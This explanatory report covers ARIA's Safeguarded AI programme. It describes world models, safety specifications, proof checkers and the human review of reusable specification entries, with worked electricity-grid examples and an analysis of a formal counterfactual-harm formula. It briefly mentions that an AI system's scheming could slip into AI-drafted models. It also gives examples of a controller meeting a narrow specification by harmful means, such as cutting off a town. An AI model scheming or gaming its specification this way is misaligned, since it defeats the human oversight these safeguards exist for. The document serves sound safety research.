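# Human-reviewed specification libraries in the ARIA Safeguarded AI programme

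## What the programme proposes and why people must check the specifications

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds ambitious science. Its 2024 founding proposal was that an AI system should control something like an electricity grid only after a mathematical proof has shown that the AI's behaviour stays within agreed limits. A short computer program called a proof checker can confirm that such a proof is valid, but not that the limits are the right ones or that the mathematics describes the actual grid.

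People have to make those two judgements, and making them afresh for every AI system would be slow. A library could reduce that work by giving many applications a shared, version-controlled store of formal models and specifications that people have already reviewed. Each reusable item in the library is an entry. ARIA has described many parts of such a library but has not published a design for the whole.

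### Three components, and a grid to try them on

ARIA (2024) gave balancing an electricity grid as one of two examples when it launched the programme. A neural network could, for instance, decide every five minutes how much each power station should generate and when each large battery should charge. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building a guarantee about such a system from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

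The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, including what happens when the AI acts. For the grid, it would cover the capacity of each line, how fast each station can change its output and how demand varies through the day. Without a world model, engineers can only constrain the controller's outputs ("never order a station above its rated maximum"), not the effects of those outputs, such as a blackout. The model can leave out anything the specification does not depend on, but it must represent two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate the probability that a given turbine fails tomorrow, but nobody can justify a probability for how a million households with electric cars will react to a tariff that no supplier has tried. The second kind is called Knightian uncertainty. To handle it, engineers include a set of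 possible behaviours in the model and require the guarantee to hold for every one of them.

The safety specification formally states, in the terms of the world model, which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. For the grid, it might require that the probability of the controller causing any customer to lose supply in the next day stays below one in 10,000. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, uses the same threshold in a sample formula about harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, unlike a score to maximise, so that there is less pressure to keep optimising.

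The verifier supplies the quantitative guarantee, in the strongest case with a proof certificate, which is evidence checkable by a small trusted program. Finding a certificate may take an enormous search, but the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, and nobody has to read the proof or understand the neural network.

The statement that a certificate has to establish looks like this in the 2024 thesis, with the notation simplified:

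For every C in I: P(the system's trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p%

Here C is one set of starting conditions and I is the infinite family of plausible ones, such as a still winter evening with a cable out of service or a windy night with hardly any demand. A test suite samples some of these conditions, while the proof covers all of them, provided that I contains them.

Suppose the specification requires only that the grid's frequency stay close to 50 hertz, the British standard. When supply runs short, a controller can meet that requirement by cutting off a town, which reduces the load and restores the frequency, and the certificate is still valid. Or suppose the specification is fine, but the world model was built before many homes installed rooftop solar panels. The proof then applies to the grid as it was before those panels were added. Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date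 with new solar installations among the programme's possible tasks.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that accounts for errors in the world model. If a controller provably meets its specification over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the controller meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε were one in 10,000 (an invented figure) and each step lasted five minutes, this lower bound would be about 97% over a day, which has 288 steps, and roughly 0.003% over a year. The true probability may be far higher, but raising the bound requires a better model rather than more proofs.

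### From a proposed change to a running controller

Dalrymple calls his 2024 workflow the "gatekeeper", and one diagram in the thesis shows the whole process. The workflow starts with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers make several copies and fine-tune each one, which means training it further for a narrower job.

One copy discusses risks and benefits with people engaged in what the diagram labels "collective deliberation", and turns the result into quantitative specifications. For the grid, hospitals, households and the network operator would argue in this discussion about how rare a blackout has to be. Another copy talks to trusted groups of experts and drafts pieces of the world model. Further copies draft pieces from scientific papers and measured data.

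Each draft is a patch, or proposed change to an entry, and goes into a version control system, which is software programmers use to record every change and undo bad ones. People audit and code-review every patch there before it is used. "Audit" is ARIA's usual word for what is elsewhere called review, which means checking whether an entry expresses what its authors mean and fits the world. The accepted patches form the full safety specification, which in the diagram includes the family I. Reviewers of the grid model are therefore also responsible for which winter evenings the proof will cover.

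Most of the remaining steps are automated. A training loop similar to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward, produces a controller that is easy to verify. Another AI system searches for a certificate. If the search finds conditions under which the controller breaks the specification, Dalrymple suggests feeding them back into training. A formally verified proof checker then checks any certificate, and the operator deploys the controller only if the checker accepts the certificate. The thesis adds a "sociotechnical gate" for the final go/no-go decision, and monitoring after deployment so that operators notice when incoming data stop matching the model.

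In the diagram, some AI systems are limited to roughly human level, while others can be strongly superhuman. The limit appears to apply to the systems that draft patches, since Dalrymple elsewhere describes them as human-level or near-human-level "copilots". This division makes sense because the checker catches bad certificates even if no one trusts the superhuman system that searches for them, but there is no equivalent checker for a subtly wrong model of household demand.

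### The root of trust

In computer security, a root of trust is the component that all other checks rely on and that nothing more basic checks. Dalrymple gives this role to the mathematical models. He argues that teams of humans must audit them if certification is to treat them as the truth about what might happen where the AI system operates. The modelling language therefore has to suit both people and the formal tools that build proofs on it.

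He also accepts that people cannot write it all by hand. He cites *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the complexity of the outside world is endless and that researchers should build in methods for capturing it rather than their own picture of it. AI therefore writes the drafts, which people review. Reviewing may be difficult too, since an engineer who could not have written the grid model must judge whether it is right. The 2024 thesis contains no experiment on this, but it sets the programme a goal of demonstrating a tool with which domain experts who are not mathematicians can develop and refine such models.

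Ammann reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Safeguarded AI*, the rewritten thesis of May 2026. As proof search scales up, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the proof checker, the specifications and the model assumptions. When AI agents can prove almost anything that is true, most of the remaining errors are in the statements that people gave them to prove.

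Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this is no reason to give up on the approach, because every AI safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can dispute them. This is a good argument against rival methods that leave their assumptions unstated, but it gives no reason to think that reviewers will find the false assumptions in a world model.

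### How much human review, on the paper's own scales

The same position paper ranks ways of making each component by how much safety they would give if they worked. The ranking does not reflect how likely they are to work.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of a pool of human judges |
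| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, with tests against human-made ones | Natural language, with a black-box AI as interpreter |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, after a full audit by human domain experts | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract physical laws | Logic at the top level, learned neural components for some human concepts |
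| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Compositional; AI does the synthesis, people audit all the parts |
| 6 | – | Hand-written and comprehensive |
| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Neither the paper nor the 2024 thesis assigns the gatekeeper a level. Its description fits Level 3 for world models and Level 5 for specifications, because both levels allow AI to do the drafting if people audit the result. Experts must fully audit the models at Level 3, but the Level 5 definition only has them audit the parts of a specification and does not require anyone to examine the whole.

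A single system can mix levels. Engineers might derive the behaviour of transformers and cables from physics, at Level 4, and settle for Level 3 on anything that depends on customers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such mixing, and say that the most rigorous levels are out of reach for social phenomena. They rate verifiers on a separate scale from 0 to 10. A formal proof relative to the world model reaches Level 9. Level 10 also requires the proof to be readable by people, which they consider unnecessary when the checker is simple enough to trust.

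### The programme from 2024 to 2026

The programme has been running since mid-2024, at first under David Dalrymple ("davidad"). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects names 22 theory projects, which are to define languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates, with data structures that suit version control. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice announced £14.2 million for the software and its interfaces, including AI assistants that help people write and review models. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA (2025) planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for the machine-learning strand.

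It never made that grant and put the £18 million into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund would soon arrive without it, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner.

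ARIA had planned to follow its early projects with a call for real deployments in cyber-physical systems, where software acts on physical equipment such as a power grid. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA dropped this call in favour of cybersecurity. Part of the stated reason is that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Existing projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA still lists grid balancing among the domains where it might demonstrate the tools, but the dropped call was the one most likely to have funded a working grid controller.

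Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, then became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical advisor. Her thesis of May 2026 gives a second reason for the change of course, which is that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use frontier AI only with quantitative guarantees, and he envisaged them using the tools to check certificates from one another's systems against internationally agreed norms. Such an agreement would have given a shared set of specifications both authority and users. Ammann aims instead to make society more resilient, so the users will be whichever firms and regulators find the results worth relying on.

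The technical areas (TAs) changed their numbers in the process.

| 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
| --- | --- |
| TA1 Scaffolding | TA1 Tooling: theory (TA1.1), infrastructure (TA1.2), human-AI interaction (TA1.3), socio-technical integration (TA1.4) |
| TA2 Machine Learning | Cancelled |
| TA3 Applications | TA2 Applications |

"TA2" therefore means the cancelled machine-learning work in a document from 2025 and applications in one from late 2026. The end date is still the end of 2027, which ARIA gave in its 2025 call for the machine-learning strand and Ammann also gives.

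ARIA published *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, on 20 May. It has since announced eight projects with total funding of £22 million, covering targets from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also kept a rolling call open for what it describes as three to six "blue teams" at roughly £2.5–3.5 million each, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives a cut-off date of 31 October 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, these teams must prove security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do, and serves as the world model in cybersecurity. A central red team will attack each verified system. If it breaks into a component whose proof is valid, the fault probably lies in the threat model or the choice of property, so the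 exercise should test the human judgements as well as the code.

### What ARIA has described of a library, and what it has not

Dalrymple and colleagues make an economic case, without figures, for reusing specifications. Thorough empirical testing costs roughly the same for each new AI system. Once satisfactory specifications and scalable verification methods exist, developers could check each further system against those specifications at a much lower cost. The saving depends on the specifications being good enough to reuse.

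The storage side is the best developed. Ammann wants programs, specifications and proofs to be structured objects instead of text files, with branching and merging that work on their meaning. If two engineers change the grid model in incompatible ways, the system should identify the constraint that their changes violate, whereas ordinary version control would show only the conflicting lines of text. It should also preserve abandoned branches as a record of where an entry came from, and keep certificates next to the world models they certify. The store would accept some writes only with a proof, and any theorem in it would be true provided that the checker and its axioms are sound. These are aims for software that teams are still building. The software would also protect proofs much better than definitions, because a database can reject an invalid theorem but cannot detect that a definition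 of "blackout" is too narrow.

The clearest commitment to human review is the older one, in the 2024 diagram, which shows people reviewing every patch. Ammann does not repeat that requirement. She writes about directing human attention to where it is most needed, so that a small team can oversee a much larger fleet of agents, and she plans tools that expose hidden assumptions and edge cases.

Both theses omit several things that a working library would need. Neither specifies what an entry must contain, how many reviewers it needs, or what qualifications they must have. Neither defines a status to show later users that an entry is approved, meaning that someone with authority has decided others may rely on it for a stated use. Neither includes a procedure for withdrawing an entry after someone finds a mistake in it, or for warning those who built on it.

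It is also not settled whether the entries would be shared. Work on the tools is open-source or permissively licensed by default, but a model of the British grid would come from an application project, and Dalrymple allowed such teams to treat their domain-specific models and libraries as their own intellectual property. Ammann accepts that applications may have proprietary or sensitive components. The closest thing to a library that ARIA has reported so far comes from one of these projects, in which a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and "built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes". Ammann lists the maintenance, standards and governance of the open tools after the programme ends among her unanswered questions.

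## Building a world model that experts can check and others can reuse

ARIA has published no procedure for writing a world-model entry, but its calls for proposals and the 2024 position paper describe most of the work. Suppose, for example, that one transformer supplies a neighbourhood where 1,000 households own electric cars, and an AI controller decides when each car may charge. Engineers want a model of this neighbourhood that other experts can check and a team in another city could adapt.

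### From a scope to a tested draft

The engineers first decide what to leave out. Their specification concerns overloads, so the model needs the transformer's limit, the households' ordinary demand and the chargers, but not the price of gas. ARIA's August 2024 call for application projects adds tests of whether a problem is suitable. Scientists should already understand it ("known in principle"), and tiny differences in the starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable ("predictable in principle"). ARIA also asked teams for a "curriculum" of test problems that grow from simple to complex. Here the first problem might cover one transformer and the last a whole city, so that reviewers can work through a small case by hand before the large one.

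Next the engineers choose modelling languages. They need three even for this small neighbourhood. A differential equation suits the transformer's temperature, which changes continuously. A Markov chain, which jumps between a few states with fixed probabilities, suits a switch that either works or has failed. They might model the repair crews with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as events happen, often several at once.

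One way to produce the draft is to write it by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues think this gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions, but that hand-written models may never be accurate enough for something like the world economy. Machine learning can extract a model from data, though many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. A language model can also write probabilistic programs, which describe what might happen by making random choices as they run. People can read such programs, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be making them predict well.

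*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's co-authors, describes an AI assistant that proposes parts of a model, suggests edits and looks for consequences that would surprise the expert. It could also search the scientific literature for hypotheses. The co-author does not want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI system's mistakes or scheming could then end up in the model.

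ARIA planned to try this in its physical applications. In the first phase, teams would draft models by hand or find existing ones, and in the second they would speed up the work with the programme's AI tools. ARIA cancelled the second phase, which would have been the most obvious chance to compare AI-assisted drafts with hand-made ones in the same domains.

The draft then needs its assumptions written down. "Each charger draws 7 kilowatts" is easy to spot. "Owners decide independently when to charge" is harder, because ordinary simulation code may have no line for it. In *Extending mass-action semantics, Part 1* (2026), Hosgood turns a system of differential equations into a diagram, using an example from a workshop on formal modelling in global health, and reports that building a formal model can expose implicit assumptions. In the slides for *Why build a categorical model?* (2026), he also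 asks how such models can help people understand science outside their own expertise, and what it means to claim that they "help make assumptions explicit". A library would need good answers to both questions, since its reviewers and later users will often come from other fields.

If the draft model predicts a range, a single observation outside that range refutes it. But a model that permits almost anything will pass every such test, so testers also have to measure how narrow its predictions are. ARIA's preference for domains with an existing predictor helps because it gives the new model a baseline to outperform.

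Finally, the entry should record the limits within which the model is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent their own domain of applicability. For models derived from physics, they suggest writing the limits into the specification, so that the AI must keep the system within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. The neighbourhood model might be valid for up to 1,000 chargers and for air temperatures between −10 and 35°C. A controller can enforce the first limit by not connecting more chargers, but it can't control the air temperature, so somebody has to monitor that while the system runs.

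### Why the programme wants a framework for many languages

In computing, an ontology is a list of the kinds of things a system can represent and the relations between them. One for the grid might contain lines, transformers and customers. Ammann instead wants a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which modellers can define the languages they need and combine them. She argues that choosing any one existing language would limit the applications too early. For example, a language of lines and customers cannot describe an epidemic, and one of discrete states is poorly suited to a continuous quantity such as temperature.

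ARIA's April 2024 call for theory proposals lists more than twenty kinds of model that the framework should ideally accommodate, including Petri nets, several families of differential equations, Markov processes and causal models. ARIA wants short descriptions of systems as different as transmission lines, epidemics and delays in business processes. Researchers in these areas often do not know one another's abstractions, and ARIA treats this gap as part of the problem to solve.

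A shared framework would help even the engineers with the transformer. The temperature in their differential equation affects the failure probability in their Markov chain. If the two models are in separate programs, someone has to write code to connect them, and no proof about either model covers that code. In a shared framework, the connection would also be defined mathematically, so a proof could use it.

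The framework should also let people state and verify how two models of the same thing are related. One model may simulate another exactly, approximate it within a known distance, or be a sound abstraction of it. Sound abstraction allows a proof about a simple model to carry over to a complicated system. Leaving probabilities aside, whenever the complicated system can move from state *x* to state *y*, the simple model must allow a move from its version of *x* to its version of *y*. The simple model may allow other moves too.

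A model can be a good approximation without meeting this condition. The co-author's reply describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but it has no certified error bound, so a safety proof about the simulated robot would not carry over to the real one.

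Because the framework is so general, a reviewer of the temperature model has to trust its definition of differential equations as well as the equation itself, so that definition becomes part of the trust base. Mathematicians must also find such a framework first, and Ammann calls the chosen approach, category theory, a "bet". Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and compose. She points out that Petri nets, electronic circuits and the syntax trees of programs are all diagrams of objects related by rules.

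ARIA intends the theory teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Its list of theory teams marks 15 projects as active and seven as closed, and still describes this document as the intended output.

### What uncertainty costs in the grid model

Suppose the neighbourhood's transformer is rated at 10 megawatts (MW). In meter readings, ordinary demand on a winter night averages 6 MW, with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW, and engineers are willing to treat it as normally distributed. All 1,000 chargers together would add another 7 MW. We can use these invented figures to calculate how the chance of an overload depends on what the model assumes about the car owners.

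| Assumption about the chargers | Chance that the load exceeds 10 MW |
| --- | --- |
| Each is on with probability 0.3, independently of the others | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Any number up to 500 may be on | Up to about 1 in 6 |
| Any number up to 1,000 may be on | Almost certain in the worst case |
| Any number of owners may want to charge, but a switch allows only 300 at once | Up to about 1 in 14,000 |

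The first model uses only probability. Its answer is precise and would just about meet a limit of one in 10,000, but it depends heavily on the owners acting independently. A new tariff that makes electricity cheap from 11 pm gives them all the same reason to plug in at once.

In the second and third models, the engineers treat the owners' behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, so the guarantee must hold for every permitted number of chargers. They keep the probabilities for ordinary demand, where they have data. Each model is therefore a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. ARIA's theory call suggests credal sets, which are convex sets of distributions, as a baseline for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same treatment for human behaviour in general, because they doubt anyone can write a model of a person that is both readable and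 highly accurate.

The drawback is that the guarantee depends only on the worst case. On most nights the real chance of an overload may be tiny, but a proof that allows for 500 chargers cannot show that the chance is below one in six. If 1,000 chargers may be on, no useful proof exists, and the operator cannot deploy the controller.

In the last row, the engineers recover a strong guarantee by changing the grid. They add a switch that never lets more than 300 cars charge at once, so whether the transformer overloads no longer depends on the owners' psychology, but the model must also cover the ways the switch can fail. The switch will also make some owners wait on nights when ordinary demand is low and the transformer could have served them.

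The 10 MW rating also involves an over-approximation. On a cold night a real transformer can carry more than its rating for a while, but the model treats overheating as possible at any load above 10 MW, whatever the weather, so it includes dangers that do not exist. A proof that the load stays under 10 MW still holds on cold nights, but keeping to that limit leaves some capacity unused. In the reply, the co-author describes this as the difference between accuracy and exactness, giving the example that a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting what it will be.

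### What the funded teams have built

Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH lead SAILS, the pharmaceutical supply-chain project with the 80 interviews and the library of process models. ARIA's programme page says the team identified and validated the most promising applications and is working with industrial partners. The page does not link to the library or name any outside reviewer, and it names no other team that has used the library.

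HASH's own account, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes further software, including Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. HASH also leads the programme's research area on how people write and audit formal models. Because HASH both makes models and designs the tools for reviewing them, an independent review of the SAILS library is more desirable.

Petri nets also appear in the programme outside HASH. A September post in the programme's public notebook, hosted by Ink & Switch (2026), proposes "stochastic dynamic coloured" Petri nets as a common language for complex systems. In these nets, tokens carry data, the data can change over time, and events can happen at random. The language would be well suited to describing a batch of vaccine that slowly warms up in a delayed lorry.

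The Topos Institute, a mathematics research organisation, has released much more that outsiders can try. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), a mathematician's blog post about a programme event, reports that ARIA largely funds the institute's UK branch and that its staff showed how to build models in CatColab. CatColab is a web application where several people can build a formal model together as a diagram. ARIA describes the related theory project as a way for stakeholders, domain experts and "computer aides" to design an auditable model of the place where an AI system will operate.

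Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023) presents an earlier tool, ModelCollab, in which users could save small stock-flow diagrams and reuse them as parts of larger ones. A stock-flow diagram shows quantities, such as the number of infected people, and the rates at which they change. Topos Institute's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) added a way to interpret these diagrams as differential equations, roughly those with polynomial terms in which certain totals stay constant. These equations suit an epidemic in which people move between groups, but the usual equations for alternating current contain sines, which are not polynomials. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users can now join models in all of CatColab's languages by letting them share variables.

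The developers are still extending CatColab towards the quantitative models that a grid needs. In a design note, *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories* (2026), Evan Patterson writes that many scientific models, including systems of differential equations, "cannot be usefully seen as categories in the small". The original design treated every model as a categorical structure, and he proposes adding a simpler kind based on sets. In July, Cuffaro was working on how to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a separate package for the equations of physics (*More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*, 2026). This is evidence on the common framework, because a team that has worked on the problem for years found that its first framework did not suit some of the most common models in science and is now widening it.

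SAGEflex is the project closest to the neighbourhood example. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster at Oxford are studying how to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to make local decisions that work well together. Power companies have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. In a 2025 announcement, the University of Oxford promised safety specifications, a curriculum of test problems and a software platform for designing and comparing controllers. The announcement describes plans, so it cannot show whether other engineers have checked the specifications.

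None of these accounts describes an outside team reviewing one of the models or building on it. ARIA's terms for the application projects may be one reason. They leave the models in their makers' ownership and let teams mark what they share as "specification information", which nobody may pass beyond the programme without the source's permission. A supply-chain company might not take part on any other terms, but a public library would need the company's permission for each item marked this way.

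### Is the open world too complex?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case against building such models for AI safety. He starts from the premise that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but nobody had proved anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such a proof does not cover the remaining risk, roughly 80%.

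He then argues that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model. Predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person, he writes, would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google scientists produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped one-millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls a similar biological proposal "wildly past the state of the art".

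The co-author's reply accepts this as an argument against exact prediction, but a safety proof may need much less. The co-author suggests that one could guarantee a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair lets the virus in. This is an over-approximation, so it would rule out even some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. The check is also easy to get wrong. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so the model would have to include those as well, and a virologist should notice if they were missing.

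The dispute is therefore about whether people can find models that are wide enough to be true but narrow enough to prove something. One commenter on the reply calls this hope "risible", and another asks what an over-approximation of human psychology would look like. The co-author does not claim to have one. The reply recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well, such as grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on individual choices that do not average out. The car owners show that a grid can also depend on such choices. Their choices average out until a tariff coordinates them, and then the engineers need the switch.

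A supporter of formal verification, commenting on Dickson's essay, argues more generally that people should design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to prove things about whatever exists, and that engineering disciplines already have formal models grounded in physics. Another commenter objects that engineers' approximations are local and specific to an application, and that engineers build in large margins against effects they cannot model. The specificity may be the more serious difficulty for a library. Large margins are compatible with over-approximation, but a model that is sound for scheduling power every five minutes may be useless for studying a short circuit, and the next user has to be able to learn that from the library entry.

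Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complexity objection and gave three replies. The first is that a model can include uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. This works for uncertainty that the modellers know about. The second is that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Such a system might show this, but its model could exist inside a neural network without anyone being able to write it down in a form that experts can check. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

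Their third reply, that every safety method relies on assumptions, applies to testing too. A self-driving car's record of a million trouble-free miles stops being a good guide to its safety once human drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. Dickson could accept this and still prefer testing, because he objects mainly to the word "guarantee" and calls rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable. Martínez Suñé, now at ARIA, replied to him that the approach does not guarantee a failure rate of zero and that specifications can include probabilities of harm. The two positions are closer than they seem, because anyone assessing the real system's safety must also estimate how likely the model is to be wrong.

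The paper's (1 − ε)ⁿ bound makes that estimate explicit. The model is right at a given step if it permits what actually happens, and the proof applies as long as the model stays right. If a model that has been right so far has at most an ε chance of going wrong at the next step, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and five-minute steps, the bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps (a little over eight hours) and 0.37 for 1,000 steps (about three and a half days).

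The bound depends on the condition "if it has been right so far". If engineers know only that each step, taken separately, has an error probability of at most ε, the bound falls to 1 − nε, which is 0.90 for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

A demanding specification needs a far smaller ε. Suppose it allows at most a one in 10,000 chance of an overload per day, and the engineers want model errors to add at most another one in 10,000. A day has 288 steps, so ε must be below about one in 2.9 million. Showing this with 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 8.6 million steps without an error, or 82 years for one transformer. Most of the engineers' confidence must therefore come from physics, safety margins and devices like the charging switch. Reuse could supply some of the rest, because 1,000 neighbourhoods with the same model would collect that many observations in a month. However,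 those observations would count as separate evidence only if the errors were independent, and a new national tariff could cause errors in every neighbourhood on the same evening.

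## Writing a formal definition of harm

A world model predicts what will happen on a grid, but engineers have to decide which predicted outcomes the controller must avoid. Safety specifications often call these outcomes "harm". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) contains a one-line sample specification based on that word. The sample is only an illustration, but it involves most of the choices that anyone writing a harm entry would have to make.

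### The sample formula, symbol by symbol

The formula limits the probability that some person comes to harm when the AI controller acts and would not have come to harm if it had done nothing:

E ω∼Ω ( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

| Part | Meaning | On the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ω | One full set of outside conditions | The weather, the faults and the habits of customers on one day |
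| Ω | All such sets, with their probabilities | Every day the model allows for |
| V and v | The people covered, and one of them | All customers, and one customer |
| S | The slot in the world model for the decision-maker | Whatever sends orders to power stations and batteries |
| WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) | The course of events if the AI fills the slot | The day with the AI in charge |
| Harmed(v)(…) | True if v comes to harm in that course of events | For instance, v loses supply |
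| ∃, ∧, ¬ | "There is", "and", "not" | |
| E | The average over Ω; a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so the average is a probability | The share of days on which the AI makes things worse for someone |

The same person v has to appear in both halves of the condition. If the controller keeps the power on in one house by cutting off another, the number of people harmed stays the same, but the second household still makes the condition true.

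Both runs also use the same ω, so the same storm arrives and the same people come home early in each. For example, a broken controller might never act, on a grid where one person comes to harm in 1% of scenarios anyway. With a shared ω, its two runs are identical, so the probability in the formula is correctly zero. If each run had its own draw of ω, harm that occurred in one run would usually not occur in the other, and the controller would seem to cause harm in about 1% of cases, a hundred times the limit.

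If heavy loading can make a cable fail, the ω shared between runs must specify the cable's hidden weakness, and the model then computes whether the cable fails in each run. The event "this cable fails at 6 pm" can't be part of ω, because the controller's decisions affect the loading.

### Why a controller that prevents most harm can fail

Suppose the engineers run the model on a million scenarios, with these invented results:

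| Scenarios | If the AI does nothing | If the AI acts | Counts against the AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,000 | One person comes to harm | Nobody does | No |
| 1,000 | One person comes to harm | The same person does | No |
| 150 | Nobody comes to harm | One person does | Yes |
| 989,850 | Nobody comes to harm | Nobody does | No |

The AI reduces the share of scenarios with harm from 1% to 0.115%. It still fails the specification because it causes new harm in 150 of a million scenarios, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit of 10⁻⁴. The 9,000 people it protects don't affect this result. A rival controller that prevents nothing and causes 99 new harms would pass, although the total harm under it would be almost nine times as high.

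An example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) supports treating caused and prevented harm so differently. It compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but doctors favour the first, which kills no one. The second kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of all patients by the paper's calculation.

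The 10% figure can't be calculated from outcome statistics alone, because it also assumes that the treatment is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it as patients who would have died. If the treatment killed only patients who were going to die anyway, the recovery rate would still be 80%, but the treatment would cause no harm in this sense.

The grid has the same problem. An operator who tried both policies for long enough could learn that harm occurs in 1% of scenarios under one and 0.115% under the other. Those two figures are compatible with any number of caused harms from zero to 1,150 in a million, and the limit of 100 lies inside that range. Two world models can therefore both fit all the data but give different results on whether the controller passes, depending on what the modellers put into ω.

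An author who doesn't want to rely on this part of the model could limit total harm to 10⁻⁴ instead. Trials can provide evidence about whether a controller meets this limit, and any controller that does also meets the thesis's limit. But the controller would have to prevent most of the 1,000 harms it didn't cause, which may be impossible.

### What the formula leaves out

The symbol ∃ means that a scenario counts as harmful if at least one person comes to harm, regardless of how many do. A controller that blacks out a city of a million people in 99 scenarios out of a million therefore passes, while one that harms a single person in 101 scenarios fails.

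For the same reason, how strict the limit is depends on the number of people in V. If each of 1,000 households has an independent one-in-10-million chance of harm per day, the chance that at least one of them comes to harm is just under 10⁻⁴. With 10 million households at the same individual risk, it is about 63%. The formula also doesn't specify a time period. A limit of 10⁻⁴ per day allows about 3.6% per year if the days are independent, so an author who copies the number into another entry may set a very different standard.

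Harmed(v) is also either true or false, so it does not reflect how severe the harm is. If a customer loses power for three days with the AI but would have lost it for only one minute without the AI, the customer counts as harmed in both runs and the AI gets no blame. An author could avoid this by defining several grades of harm and applying the formula to each.

Doing nothing is a natural baseline for a device added to a working grid. But if the AI has replaced the human operators, doing nothing may mean that nobody balances the grid. Almost everyone would then lose supply in the comparison run, so almost nothing the AI did could count as harm, and a proof that it met the specification would guarantee very little. The operators' previous procedures would be a better baseline, but somebody would have to write them down in enough detail for the model to run them.

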